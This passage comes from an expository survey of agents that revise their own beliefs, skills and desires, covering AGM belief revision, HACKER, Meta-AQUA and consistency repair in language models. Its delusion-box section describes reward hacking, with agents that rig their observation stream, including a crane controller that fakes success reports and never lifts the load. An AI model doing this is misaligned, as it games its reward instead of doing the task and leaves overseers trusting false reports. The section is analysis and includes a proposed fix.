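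Sometimes the best repair is to give up the inference that produced the contradiction. Doyle gives the example of an aspiring mathematician who believes that there are far more irrational numbers than rational ones. He also knows that there is an irrational number between any two rationals, and a rational number between any two irrationals. The two kinds therefore seem to alternate, so there should be about as many of each. Mathematicians accept all of these facts, so to become one, he has to give up his inference that they conflict.

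B3 is harder to carry out, and Doyle had no method to suggest. A man might tell his family that a ladder is safe but always find an excuse not to climb it. To find out what he believes, he has to ask what beliefs and intentions would explain his behaviour. Doyle describes this as constructing "imaginary" attitudes after the fact, so the result may be an invented explanation of the kind Nisbett and Wilson studied. Nothing in B3 would help SEAN tell an invented explanation from an accurate one.

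B1 raises the question of whom to believe. *Belief Operations for Motivated BDI Agents* (Krümpelmann, Thimm and colleagues, 2008) describes an agent that ranks each report by the credibility of its source and, when reports conflict, believes the more credible one. The paper's example is a murder mystery. Dave tells Alice, a police officer, that on Wednesday he overheard Bob wishing his wife Evelyn dead. Evelyn was killed on Friday, so Alice suspects Bob. But Bob was away on both days. Dave confirms this with the evidence that Evelyn went jogging, which she did only when Bob was away. Dave also saw Carl, Evelyn's former lover, in the house on Wednesday, although Carl denies meeting her that day. Alice infers that Carl made the threat and killed Evelyn.

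Dave had heard the threat from another room and filled in Bob's name himself, but he reported the name as something he had heard. Ranking the witnesses by honesty would therefore not have exposed the mistake. A record of Dave's reasons would have shown that the name was his assumption.

### What makes a repair rational

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* traces the formal study of these problems to two traditions, one in philosophy and one in computer science, where Doyle's early reason maintenance programs were influential. The best-known theory is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It sets out conditions that any rational change of belief should satisfy, but does not give a program for making the change.

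AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set A, which includes everything that logically follows from its members. There are three operations on this set:

- Expansion (A + x) adds the belief x and everything that now follows.
- Contraction (A − x) removes x, along with enough other beliefs that x no longer follows.
- Revision (A * x) adds x and keeps the result consistent.

An agent can revise its beliefs by first removing the opposite of the new belief and then adding the new belief:

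A * x = (A − ¬x) + x

A rational contraction, which removes a belief x from a belief set, has to satisfy eight postulates. It must produce another belief set, add nothing new, leave the set unchanged if x wasn't in it, and remove x unless x is a logical truth. It must treat logically equivalent beliefs alike, and removing x and then adding it back must restore everything that was lost. The last two postulates relate removing "x and y" to removing x or y alone.

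Suppose the crane program starts with three beliefs: p, that the crane went up; q, that the cable held; and r, that the load goes up whenever p and q are both true. When it learns that the load did not go up, it must first give up its belief that the load went up. The largest sets of its starting beliefs that it can keep are {p, q}, {p, r} and {q, r}. In AGM, the agent chooses among them by ranking its beliefs by epistemic entrenchment and giving up less entrenched beliefs before more entrenched ones. If r is the most entrenched and q the least, the program keeps r and p and concludes that the cable failed.

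A program that follows AGM can't conclude that the sensors are wrong, because revision always accepts the new information. The program could get around this by revising its beliefs with "The sensors report that the load did not go up", which it can accept even if the report is false. But then it has to decide whether to trust the report, and AGM has no rule for what to treat as a report and what to treat as a fact.

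The postulate about restoring lost beliefs has also been controversial. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gave the example of someone who reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and infers that she had a child. The reader then learns that the book is a novel and gives up both beliefs. Later, a reliable historian says that Cleopatra did have a child. The postulate implies that the reader should also believe again that she had a son, although the novel was the only source for that. A reason maintenance system would avoid this mistake, since its reason for believing that she had a son would still be invalid.

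Doyle (1991), in *Rational Belief Revision*, objected to the principle behind such postulates, that an agent should keep as many of its beliefs as possible. Logic requires only that beliefs be consistent and inferences sound. The reasons for keeping beliefs are economic, since beliefs are useful and take effort to acquire. An agent should therefore also consider a belief's disadvantages, and some beliefs are not worth having. Winston Smith, the hero of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would be better off not knowing certain facts, because he will be tortured if he reveals them. Many people would find it painful to learn that their spouse is unfaithful unless they also had enough evidence to do something about it. A program may also not have time to remove every inconsistency.

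Doyle therefore proposed that an agent should choose whichever set of beliefs it prefers overall. He proved that an agent that contracts its beliefs this way always satisfies three of the eight AGM postulates but may violate the other five. It might, for example, drop an unwelcome belief when asked to remove something it never believed. An agent that always prefers having more information, however, satisfies all eight.

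Doyle also objected to how AGM handles ties. If p and q are equally entrenched, the agent has to give up both, even though giving up either would be enough. The crane program would then believe neither that the crane went up nor that the cable held. He thought the agent should be able to pick one to give up, as a person picks between two equally short routes home.

An order of entrenchment also has to rank every belief against every other, whereas real preferences rank only some of them. An agent might prefer a belief because it is more specific, more recent, more probable or from a better authority, and these criteria can conflict. For example, it may prefer to believe that Quakers are pacifists and that Republicans are not. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, and neither category is more specific than the other, so specificity can't settle whether to believe he was a pacifist.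 Doyle proved that no method of combining such partial preferences satisfies all the conditions one would want. SEAN doesn't need a complete ranking, because one policy can override another in a particular case. But someone has to supply the overriding policy, and without one SEAN still chooses at random.

Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, describes reason maintenance as a "foundations" approach, in which an agent holds a belief only if it has a satisfactory reason for it. AGM takes a "coherence" approach, in which beliefs need to fit together and the agent can keep them without remembering where they came from. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* presents a proof that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. The difference still matters for an agent that examines itself, because two agents might make the same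 revisions while only one has a record it can consult to explain its beliefs.

### Repairing a language model's answers

A language model has no list of beliefs to inspect, and it may contradict itself when asked about the same subject in different ways. In 2023, Nora Kassner and colleagues built REFLEX, a system that finds and repairs some of these contradictions. Given a question, REFLEX asks the model for statements that would support or undermine each possible answer, and asks how confident the model is in each statement. It then builds a graph of the statements and the inferences between them. A separate program, called a constraint solver, looks for the set of answers that removes as much conflict as possible while overriding the model's confident beliefs as little as possible.

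Suppose a model accepts three statements: whales are fish (confidence 0.6), no fish has lungs (0.95), and whales have lungs (0.9). They can't all be true. If the model restores consistency by rejecting the statements with the lowest total confidence, it rejects the claim that whales are fish. Confidence plays the same role here as entrenchment does in AGM.

REFLEX made the answers 8 to 11 percentage points more consistent, while their overall accuracy stayed about the same. A repair can go wrong if the model is more confident in its false answers than in its true ones. If its confidence that whales have lungs had been only 0.5, the same method would have concluded that they don't. REFLEX also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model can contradict itself again when it is used without REFLEX.

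Diego Calanzone, Stefano Teso and Antonio Vergari changed the weights themselves in a method they published in 2025. They trained a model to reduce a loss that is high when its answers are likely to break a logical rule:

loss = −log P(the answers satisfy the rule)

Consider the rule "If an albatross is a bird, it has wings". Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 that an albatross is a bird but only 0.4 that it has wings. If we treat the two answers as independent, the chance of breaking the rule is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The chance of satisfying it is then 0.46, and the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that chance, is about 0.78. Raising the probability of wings to 0.9 reduces the loss to about 0.09. Lowering the probability that an albatross is a bird would reduce the loss too, which is why the training also uses known facts.

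Training on even a limited set of facts made the models contradict themselves less, and some of the improvement carried over to similar facts outside the training data. But compared with SEAN, both methods leave little for the model to do. The engineers decide that consistency matters and set up the repair, and the model forms no intention to change its beliefs.

### Changing a belief for its effects

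The beliefs discussed so far were at fault because they conflicted with something else. Doyle also lists two policies for beliefs with unwelcome effects. B6 applies to beliefs that make an agent unhappy now, and B7 to beliefs that might cause trouble later.

B6 applies when an agent's assumptions support an unhappy outlook but could also support a happier one. The bad singer infers that he is a terrible person. From the same fact he could infer that he should take singing lessons, or that it's lucky he enjoys singing alone. Doyle also suggests that he could earn good money by singing until people pay him to stop. The singer can still believe that he sings badly while replacing one inference with another. This is the least troubling way to change a belief for its effects, because the original inference was poor anyway. But B6 doesn't require the new outlook to have better support than the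 old one, so it could also lead an agent to ignore a justified worry.

For B7, Doyle mentions a business executive who becomes a Republican because the superiors who decide promotions are Republican. His main example is the wager of Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician and philosopher. Pascal reasoned that if God exists, believers go to Heaven and unbelievers suffer forever in Hell. If God doesn't exist, believers miss out on some earthly pleasures. Since the eternal outcomes matter so much more, he concluded that it is better to believe.

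The argument works with finite numbers too, if they are large enough. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that God exists, and gives Heaven a value of 1,000,000, Hell a value of −1,000,000, a life of pleasure 100 and a life without it 0. The expected values are:

- Believing: 0.001 × 1,000,000 + 0.999 × 0 = 1,000
- Not believing: 0.001 × (−1,000,000) + 0.999 × 100 = −900.1

A well-known objection to the wager is that there might be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest, in which case the same reasoning could favour not believing. Even if the wager succeeds, it shows only that believing would be a good idea. It provides no evidence that God exists, so someone who accepts the argument still has to find a way to believe in God.

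Doyle calls his solution a "leap of faith". SEAN deliberates about the wager and forms an intention to believe in God. It carries out the intention by entering the belief as a premise, whose only support is the record that SEAN adopted it. In Doyle's terms, the wager causes the belief but is not a reason for it. If SEAN later found a mistake in the wager, it would lose its reason for the intention but keep the belief.

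This alone would not protect the belief from other evidence, so SEAN also adopts policies that defend the belief whenever it is involved in a contradiction. Doyle suggests that people may find it hard to stick to a new position because it is easy to adopt a belief but hard to adopt all the policies and procedures that would make the belief affect their decisions.

Protecting a chosen belief can do a lot of damage. Suppose the crane program decides it would work faster if it believed that its cable could never break, so it adds this belief as a premise and protects it. When the cable snaps and the load stays on the ground, the program can't consider the correct explanation. It has to conclude that it imagined raising the crane or that its sensors are wrong. If a second camera confirms the first, it has to reject that evidence too. With each new piece of evidence, it has to give up another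 accurate belief unless it gives up the protected one.

### Whether anyone can believe at will

In his essay "Deciding to Believe", the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people can't acquire beliefs just by deciding to. He thought this was because of what a belief is, not because of a limitation of human psychology like the inability to blush on command. To believe something is to take it to be true. If someone could acquire a belief at will, they could acquire it whether or not it was true, and they would know that. They could then hardly regard it as a belief about how things are.

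SEAN seems to do what Williams rules out. It keeps a record that it adopted its belief by choice, and that record is the belief's only support. Doyle could reply that what SEAN adopted works like a belief, because SEAN draws inferences from it and acts on it. On Williams's view, it would be closer to a policy of reasoning as if God existed. A lawyer can argue on the assumption that her client is innocent without believing it. She can keep the assumption whatever the evidence, because she never adopted it as a view about what happened.

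Williams's argument depends on the person knowing how they acquired the belief. In 1990, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett imagined a community, the Credamites, who can form beliefs at will when it would be useful but immediately forget that they have done so, so the beliefs don't seem odd to them. If such people are possible, Williams has shown at most that nobody can believe at will while remaining fully aware of doing so. SEAN could imitate the Credamites by deleting its record of the decision and inventing another reason for the belief. But it keeps such records to trace its beliefs back to its decisions, and it could no longer do that for this belief.

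The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi explains the difficulty by distinguishing two kinds of control over attitudes. People have evaluative control over a belief because they form it by answering a question for themselves. Someone who looks at the sky and concludes that it will rain has settled whether it will rain, and so believes it will. People have managerial control when they treat an attitude as something to act on, much as they might rearrange furniture. Someone who is too confident about their driving might watch videos of accidents to make themselves less confident.

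A reward for believing that it will rain gives someone a reason to want the belief, but it has no bearing on whether it will rain, so it can't lead them to the belief through evaluative control. It can only motivate them to manage themselves by taking steps to bring the belief about. Hieronymi's distinction therefore allows for a good deal of deliberate change in belief and explains why that change has to be indirect.

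In Doyle's design, SEAN changes its mind about the cable and adopts its faith in God by the same procedure, forming an intention and then adding a reason. The reason it adds about the cable is that the crane went up and the load didn't, which bears on whether the cable snapped, but in the wager its only reason for believing in God is that it has decided to believe. A designer who wanted to prevent leaps of faith could require every reason SEAN enters for a belief to bear on whether the belief is true, though the program would need some way to recognise such reasons.

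People can still bring about a belief indirectly, sometimes in ordinary ways. The philosopher Richard Feldman pointed out that someone who wants to believe the lights are on can turn them on. The person changes the world, and the belief then follows from good evidence. Pascal advised people who accepted his wager but could not believe to do what believers do, taking holy water and having masses said, until faith came. The ambitious executive could similarly spend his evenings with Republicans and read only their newspapers.

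These routes work by giving people experiences that influence their beliefs in the usual way, so they may end up with reasons that seem good to them. This makes the new belief more stable than SEAN's bare premise. It also makes the mistake harder to find, because the executive may sincerely explain his politics by citing the articles he has read rather than the promotion that led him to read them. Williams accepted that people might use such methods, or even hypnosis, but thought it deeply irrational to aim at a belief without regard to its truth. As with the cable, a person would have to keep removing other beliefs that threatened the new one.

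### The delusion box

An artificial agent could also control what it perceives. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau examined this possibility in their 2011 paper "Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents". They imagined giving an agent a delusion box, a device that can change its observations before they reach it. The agent chooses the program that the box runs. If e is what the agent would have observed and d is the program, the agent observes:

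o = d(e)

The agent could leave e unchanged, or make the box show it the same pleasant picture forever. Ring and Orseau asked which agents would choose to deceive themselves. Their agents were variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected utility. The variants differed in what gave them utility:

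| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box to deceive itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward signal that is part of its observations | Yes, to give itself the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached a goal | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
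| Knowledge-seeking | Observations from which it learns about its environment | No, not as a lasting strategy |

Suppose a reinforcement-learning agent operates the crane and receives a reward of 1 each time its sensor reports a successful lift. It has 100 turns, and real lifts succeed 80% of the time, so it can expect a total reward of 80 from doing the job. If it spends one turn setting the box to report success, it will receive 99 from the remaining turns. It will therefore set the box this way, even though it never lifts the load.

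The goal-seeking agent does no better, because it recognises its goal only by what it observes. The prediction-seeking agent also fails, because the easiest observations to predict are ones that never change, and the box can provide them. The knowledge-seeking agent gains no information from these, because an observation it can predict with certainty provides −log₂(1) = 0 bits. Once it has learned how the box works, it learns more by looking at the real world.

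Ring and Orseau supported these results with arguments about ideal agents. They could not test the results by running AIXI, because no computer can consider every computable environment. The results show self-deception only in a limited sense. The reinforcement-learning agent may know that the load is still on the ground, and it chooses the box because it correctly believes that the box will give it the reward. Unlike Pascal's convert, it does not need to believe the false observations it has arranged to receive.

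The agents' weakness is that their utility depends directly on what they observe. In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed that an agent should first use its observations to infer a model of the world, then calculate its utility from the state of the world in that model. A crane operator designed this way would value lifting the load over a report that the load had been lifted. As long as its model was accurate, it would expect the box to leave the load on the ground and would have no reason to use it. It would also have a reason to keep its sensors working, since it would need them to find out whether the cable had held.

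## Programs that notice and repair faults in their own skills

When the crane's cable snaps, SEAN can give up its belief that the cable held. If cables snap every week, the fault is probably in its lifting procedure, which may never check what a load weighs. In the early 1970s Gerald Sussman, who later supervised Doyle's thesis, wrote HACKER, a program that repaired faults in its own procedures. *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (Sussman 1973) describes it as a problem solver that gets better with practice. HACKER keeps a library of procedures, filed by the type of problem they solve. If none fits a new problem, it writes one from what it knows about the subject and about programming, tries it, and patches it when it fails.

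### Building a tower in the wrong order

HACKER works in a simulated world of blocks on a table, with a hand that lifts one block at a time. The hand can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it, and can put it down only where there is room. *Teaching of Procedures* (Sussman, 1972) describes an early version that started with a single procedure, for putting one block on another. A comment in the procedure listed both requirements.

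Suppose block C is on block A, and someone asks HACKER to put A on B. The move fails with the message "unsatisfied prerequisite". HACKER reads the comment, finds that A's top is not clear, and adds steps to clear it. It has no procedure for clearing a block, so it writes one from two facts: a clear top has nothing on it, and a block is no longer on A once it is on something else. The new procedure moves each block by calling the original move procedure, which now clears that block first. HACKER can therefore take apart a stack of any height after one failure with one block in the way.

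A tower causes a different kind of trouble. HACKER has to put A on B and B on C, starting with all three blocks on the table, and it writes the steps in the order in which it received them:

1. Put A on B, and protect this result.
2. Put B on C, and protect this result.

Protecting a result means marking it so that later steps must not undo it. The first step works, but the second needs the top of B to be clear, so HACKER tries to move A off B and gets the message "protection violation".

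HACKER then works back through the steps that led to the error, looking for an alternative. It could put A somewhere else, but any way of clearing B would break the same protection. It can't skip the clearing, because the hand can't lift B with A on top, and making space on C first wouldn't help. So the second step can't be done after the first. But the protection exists only because the first step came first, so HACKER swaps the two. The new procedure puts B on C and then A on B, and it works for any three blocks that start on the table.

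Sussman had not yet coded this kind of debugging when he wrote the 1972 report. The finished program also identified the type of bug before choosing a patch.

### Visible errors and underlying bugs

In his account of HACKER, Doyle distinguishes visible errors from the bugs that cause them. He lists four visible errors: unsatisfied prerequisites, protection violations, failed actions (including slips and mechanical breakdowns), and déjà vu, where the program detects that it is repeating itself. HACKER checked for only one kind of repetition, moving the same block twice in a row, which counted as an error because the first move should have put the block in the right place.

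Beneath these errors are five types of bug:

| Bug type | What goes wrong | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite missing | The plan has no step to bring about something an action needs | Posting a letter without a stamp |
| Prerequisite clobbers brother | Meeting one requirement of an action undoes another requirement of the same action | Turning on the light to photograph a sleeping baby, which wakes the baby |
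| Prerequisite clobbers brother goal | Preparing for one action undoes the result of another action that the overall goal also needs | Papering a wall, then opening it up to fit new wiring |
| Strategy clobbers brother | One strategy turns up information that might have let an earlier, failed strategy succeed | Searching old letters for a friend's address after failing to phone her, and finding her number |
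| Anomalous | Anything else | |

The tower fits the third type. Clearing B is a prerequisite for moving B, and it undoes "A on B", which the finished tower also needs.

One visible error can have several causes. If an action fails because its prerequisite is not met, the plan may have left out a step, or it may have met the prerequisite and then undone it. HACKER therefore checks whether the prerequisite was met at any earlier point in the attempt, and whether meeting it now would conflict with its current goals. It also compares the failed attempt with a stored pattern for each type of bug. It can then look up a patch for the bug. A program that patched only the visible error might have added a step to put A back on B after moving B, which would have produced the tower but built part of it twice.

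Sussman supplied the bug types, the patterns for recognising them and the patches. HACKER found which of its procedures had which bug, and it could apply one general patch to procedures that Sussman had never seen. He hoped that about 50 coding tricks would cover almost all programming knowledge. But the flowchart for diagnosing errors has no entry for failed actions, so HACKER could not have diagnosed a slipping motor in a robot hand.

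Even in the world of blocks, some faults fell outside the list. Tate (1975), in *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, examined a version of the tower problem that HACKER classed as anomalous. The goal is the same, but C starts on top of A. If HACKER begins by putting A on B, it has to take A off again to move B. If it swaps the goals and begins by putting B on C, it then has to clear A, which means moving C out from under B. Both orders violate a protection. HACKER's response is to allow the violation, and it ends up with five steps:

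1. Take C off A.
2. Put A on B.
3. Take A off B.
4. Put B on C.
5. Put A on B.

The best plan has three steps: take C off A, put B on C, and put A on B. HACKER could not find this plan because it could only reorder the goals as whole units, and the plan starts on one goal, completes the other and then returns to the first. Tate's program, INTERPLAN, found it by moving the prerequisite that caused the conflict, clearing A, to the front. In other problems, a program cannot undo a step and repeat it. For example, if a program swapping the values of two computer registers copies the first value into the second register, it destroys the second value, which it still needed to copy into the first.

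### Doyle's version of HACKER

HACKER followed what Doyle called a "ritual self-examination". It changed its procedures without deciding to, and it had to reconstruct what it had been trying to do from the traces left by the failed program. SEAN would already have this information in its records of reasons, intentions and actions. Doyle therefore rewrote HACKER, in informal English, as three plans that SEAN could carry out and inspect like its other plans.

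DEVELOP creates a new skill. If the library already contains a suitable procedure, SEAN tests it. Otherwise SEAN builds one, either by generalising part of a plan for a similar problem or by combining existing procedures from scratch. In the first case, it also makes the old plan call the new procedure, so that later improvements help with both problems. The second method is harder, partly because it can introduce several bugs at once, and each makes the others harder to find. Once the procedure works, SEAN compiles it into a faster, more specialised form.

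CRITICIZE checks a plan for bugs that SEAN has met before. Each known bug has a policy that recognises it and suggests a revision. SEAN chooses one revision, makes it, and checks the plan again, because two revisions made together might be incompatible.

DEBUG looks for new bugs:

1. SEAN simulates the procedure. If the description of a step says that Q will hold afterwards provided P holds before, SEAN checks for P and, if it finds it, adds Q to the simulated situation.
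2. If something goes wrong, SEAN classifies the bug.
3. It decides whether the bug is worth remembering. A finger that slips while dialling a phone number isn't, but a bug that is likely to recur should become a new policy for CRITICIZE to use.
4. It patches the procedure, then runs CRITICIZE and DEBUG again.

The third step would let the list of known bugs grow with experience. Doyle knew of no method for this step, because nobody had explored how a program should tell a one-off accident from a lasting fault.

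### When a skill no longer fits its description

Doyle gives five policies, S1 to S5, that would prompt SEAN to work on its skills. The examples below apply them to the crane.

- **S1:** If SEAN will need to achieve something in future, it should construct a procedure for it, describe it and file it under that aim. It might do this a month before it has to start lifting pianos.
- **S2:** If a skill fails in a normal situation, it is broken, and SEAN should restore it. The crane drops a load that it lifted without trouble last week.
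- **S3:** If a skill fails in a situation that is exceptional or that nobody considered, SEAN should extend its skills to cover the case. The usual method makes the load swing dangerously in a gale.
- **S4:** If a skill works but has bad side effects, SEAN should repair it to avoid them. The crane lifts each piano and scratches the lid.
- **S5:** If a skill has unexpected good effects, SEAN should extract a new skill from it. A swinging load knocks down a wall that was due for demolition.

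All of these policies except S1 require SEAN to compare what a skill did with the effects predicted in its description. The description also has to specify which situations are normal for the skill, so that SEAN can tell a broken skill from one used outside them.

A procedure can stop matching its description without changing. Doyle gives several causes. A person may start using a skill for a new purpose, as Doyle did when he taught his first class and found that his way of speaking needed work. The body may change, so that an ageing person can no longer do what he thinks he can. Or the surroundings may change, as in Doyle's example of moving to the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong. A jump that raises someone 40 centimetres on Earth would raise them about 2.4 metres there without a heavy spacesuit.

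There are two ways to remove such a mismatch. The newcomer to the Moon can learn to push off more gently, so that the skill matches its description again, or can keep jumping as before and expect to go higher.

DEBUG would miss this kind of fault because it tests a procedure by simulating it, and the simulation takes each step's effects from its description. If the description is still the one for Earth, the simulated jump goes up 40 centimetres and the procedure passes. SEAN would discover the problem only by acting and comparing the result with its prediction.

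### Noticing that something is wrong

Michael Anderson and Donald Perlis proposed a general method, the metacognitive loop, for making programs less brittle, meaning less likely to fail completely in situations their designers did not foresee. One of their examples was a driverless vehicle in a desert race that ran into a fence its sensors did not detect and kept trying to drive forward. The vehicle could have detected that it was trying to move and failing without knowing anything about fences. The loop has three stages. The program first notes an anomaly, which is a difference between what it expects and what it observes. It then assesses how serious the anomaly is and what may have caused it. Finally, it chooses and carries out a response, such as asking for help, trying another procedure or relearning a skill, and monitors whether the anomaly goes away.

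With Tim Oates and Waiyian Chong, they tested the loop on programs that learn from rewards. Each program moved around a grid of 8 by 8 squares with rewards in two opposite corners. In one arrangement, the first corner was worth 10 points and the second cost 10. After 10,000 turns the researchers changed the rewards without warning, for instance by swapping them, and ran the program for another 10,000. They compared three standard learning methods with and without the loop. One was Q-learning, which stores a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in square s and updates it after each move:

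Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the square the program reaches, and the maximum is over the actions a′ it could take from there. The learning rate α sets how far each experience shifts the value, and γ discounts later rewards.

This method can adapt to the swap by itself, but slowly. Suppose α is 0.5, all values start at 0, and early on the program steps once into the corner that loses it 10 points. The value of that move falls to −5, so the program avoids it. After the swap the same move would earn 10 points, but the program will try it only when it moves at random. If it does that 5% of the time and has four directions to choose from, it will make the move about once in every 80 times it stands next to the corner. If it discards everything it has learned, all four directions have equal values again, and it will make the move about once in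 every four times.

The simplest version of the loop kept expectations about the rewards and, after three violations, threw out all its learned values and began again. This helped most when the change in rewards was large. It could do harm when the change was small, because most of what the program had learned was still useful. A more advanced version first estimated the size of the change, and could leave the values alone or explore more for a while instead of starting over. The experiment is an easy test of starting over, since a program can relearn a grid of 64 squares quickly. Starting over would do more harm in a vehicle that then had to relearn how to drive.

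Anderson and Perlis didn't have to list the possible changes in the world, but they did choose which expectations the program monitored. If a third corner began to give 50 points and the program never went there, its usual rewards would still arrive on time, so it would not detect the change. In a later and more general version, Matthew Schmill and colleagues connected three networks of categories, one for signs of trouble, one for kinds of failure and one for kinds of response. A designer could then prepare a program for sensor failure without describing each way a particular sensor might fail. The program could still diagnose only the kinds of failure in the network.

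### Explaining a mistake in reasoning

Starting over is a crude repair because it doesn't require the program to identify what went wrong. In the 1990s, Michael Cox and Ashwin Ram built Meta-AQUA, a program that tried to identify the causes of its own failures. Its skill was understanding stories by explaining whatever seemed odd in them.

In the main example, Meta-AQUA processes a story in which a police dog at an airport barks at a passenger's luggage. Its background knowledge includes the rule that dogs bark at animate things that threaten them, so barking at luggage is odd. It guesses that the dog somehow feels threatened by the luggage. Later in the story, it turns out that the dog had detected drugs. Meta-AQUA's background knowledge had therefore ruled out something that happened, and its explanation of the barking was wrong.

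Meta-AQUA kept a record of its reasoning and compared it with stored patterns of how reasoning fails. These patterns serve the same purpose as HACKER's bug types. They link a visible failure, such as a contradiction or an inability to find any explanation, to a cause, such as missing knowledge, wrong knowledge, or knowledge filed where the program didn't look for it. In this case, the match showed that the program's idea of barking was too narrow and that it had no explanation involving drugs.

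Meta-AQUA then formed goals to learn. One was to reconcile its idea of barking with the story, and another was to be able to tell the two explanations for barking apart. To meet these goals, it broadened its idea of what a dog can bark at, generalised the new explanation to cover other dogs and other contraband, and filed both explanations so that it could retrieve the right one next time. The order of these steps mattered, as it did with the tower, because if Meta-AQUA generalised an explanation after filing it, the filing might no longer suit it. Cox and Ram therefore treated learning as a planning problem and gave it to Nonlin, a planner that Tate had written after INTERPLAN.

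A learning goal is closer to an intention to change than anything in HACKER, because the program represents a change to its own knowledge as a goal, then plans how to achieve it. But Cox and Ram had written the patterns that produced these goals, and Meta-AQUA could not explain a failure that matched none of them. It also depended on the story to correct its mistakes. If the story had ended before anyone opened the luggage, it would have kept believing that the luggage had frightened the dog.

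### Agents that rewrite the descriptions of their actions

The newcomer to the Moon could keep the same jump and change what they expected from it. Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, in *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, took this approach with belief-desire-intention agents, whose programmers usually write all the plans in advance. Their example is a robot that patrols numbered waypoints. Its description of the move from waypoint 0 to waypoint 1 is:

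{at(0)} move(0, 1) {−at(0), +at(1)} [4]

The robot has to be at 0 before the move. Afterwards it should stop believing it is at 0 and start believing it is at 1. The final number is a threshold for failures.

After every action the robot compares the change in its beliefs with the description and records the change as a success or a failure. The log has a fixed length and drops its oldest entries, so occasional failures spread over a long period don't add up. Suppose an obstacle appears between 0 and 1, and each time the robot steers around it, it ends up at waypoint 3. After four such failures the robot stops trusting its description and writes a new one from the log, giving more weight to recent failures. If it ended up at 3 in the first two failures and stayed at 0 in the last two, the weights are:

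- Arrived at 3: 1 + 2 = 3
- Stayed at 0: 3 + 4 = 7

It would then conclude that the move does nothing. If all four failures took it to 3, it would conclude that move(0, 1) now leads to 3.

Next, an automated planner uses the new description, along with those of the robot's other actions, to look for a sequence of actions that has the effect given in the old description. In the second case, it may find move(0, 1) followed by move(3, 1). The name of the first move is now misleading, but its new description gives the actual destination. The robot then substitutes this sequence for the old move throughout its plans.

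Stringer and colleagues tested the method on five waypoints, with a fault that sent the robot to waypoint 2 instead of 1. The robot always had the four moves in its original plan, and each of the other possible moves was available with a certain probability. They ran ten trials at each probability:

| Chance that each extra move is available | Plans repaired, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3 |
| 20% | 7 |
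| 30% | 7 |
| 40% | 8 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 60% | 10 |
| 70% | 9 |
| 80% to 100% | 10 at each level |

These figures mostly reflect how often a detour existed. The robot can always go from waypoint 2 to waypoints 3 and 4, so it can reach waypoint 1 if it can move there directly from at least one of the three. If each of those moves is available with probability p, the chance of a detour is 1 − (1 − p)³, which is 27% when p is 10% and 88% when p is 50%. The trials came close to this, with 3 and 9 repairs out of 10, so the method seems to have found a repair nearly whenever there was one. However, the trials included only one kind of fault and a log with no misleading entries.

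The robot needs no list of obstacles, and it can learn an outcome that nobody predicted. Its designers still decide how many failures are too many and how long the log should be. They also assume that the robot perceives its surroundings correctly, so a faulty position sensor would lead it to rewrite accurate descriptions. The robot also treats everything that changed during an action as a single outcome. If a second robot is sometimes nearby when it arrives, "arrived at 1" and "arrived at 1 and saw another robot" count as unrelated results. It can't yet learn a new precondition, such as that a move works only in dry weather.

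The robot can also correct a description that has become wrong again. If someone removes the obstacle, move(0, 1) leads to 1 once more. The robot expects to arrive at 3, so it records these moves as failures, and after enough of them it restores the original description. But the published rules don't seem to restore the original plan. The planner would look for a replacement that reaches 3, the destination in the revised description, and might choose move(0, 3). The robot would then travel from 0 to 3 to 1 although the direct route was open. SEAN's reason maintenance system could avoid this if the only reason for the detour was the belief that the direct route was blocked, because SEAN would drop the detour when it gave up that belief.

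## Changing desires, intentions and values

A robot can discover that a skill is broken by comparing the actual outcome with the one predicted in the skill's description. Desires come with no such predictions, so an agent needs another way to find fault with them. It might have a desire about that desire. In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a drug addict who craves his drug but wants the craving not to move him. He takes the drug anyway, and feels he has done so against his will.

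### Wanting to want something else

Frankfurt called a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have or lack some desire a second-order desire. A person's will is whichever first-order desire actually moves them to act. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will. Lecture notes from Pomona College explain the difference between second-order desires and volitions with Frankfurt's example of a doctor who treats addicts. The doctor wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them, but he doesn't want to take the drug, so he has a second-order desire without a second-order volition. The unwilling addict has a second-order volition because he wants his desire to abstain to determine what he does.

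Frankfurt thought that second-order volitions make someone a person. He called creatures without them wantons, a group in which he included animals, young children and some adults. A wanton addict may want both the drug and the money it costs, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. Wantons can still reason well about how to get what they want, so a program could be both an excellent planner and a wanton.

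SEAN could avoid being a wanton, since it can have desires about its own desires. It would also find it easier than the addict to drop an unwanted desire, because it can do so by defeating the reasons for that desire. The addict's craving has a chemical cause that persists whatever he thinks of it.

It is less clear that a higher-order desire should always override a first-order one. The Pomona notes raise the possibility that someone could be freer by acting on a first-order desire they wish they didn't have. A gay man whose family taught him to be ashamed of his attraction to men might be an example. He wants to lose the attraction, but he may be better off losing the shame instead.

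### Where the questions stop

In 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson objected that second-order desires can also conflict or be at fault. If an addict needs a second-order desire to judge his craving, he seems to need a third-order desire to judge that one, and so on without end. *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) traces Frankfurt's attempts to stop this regress.

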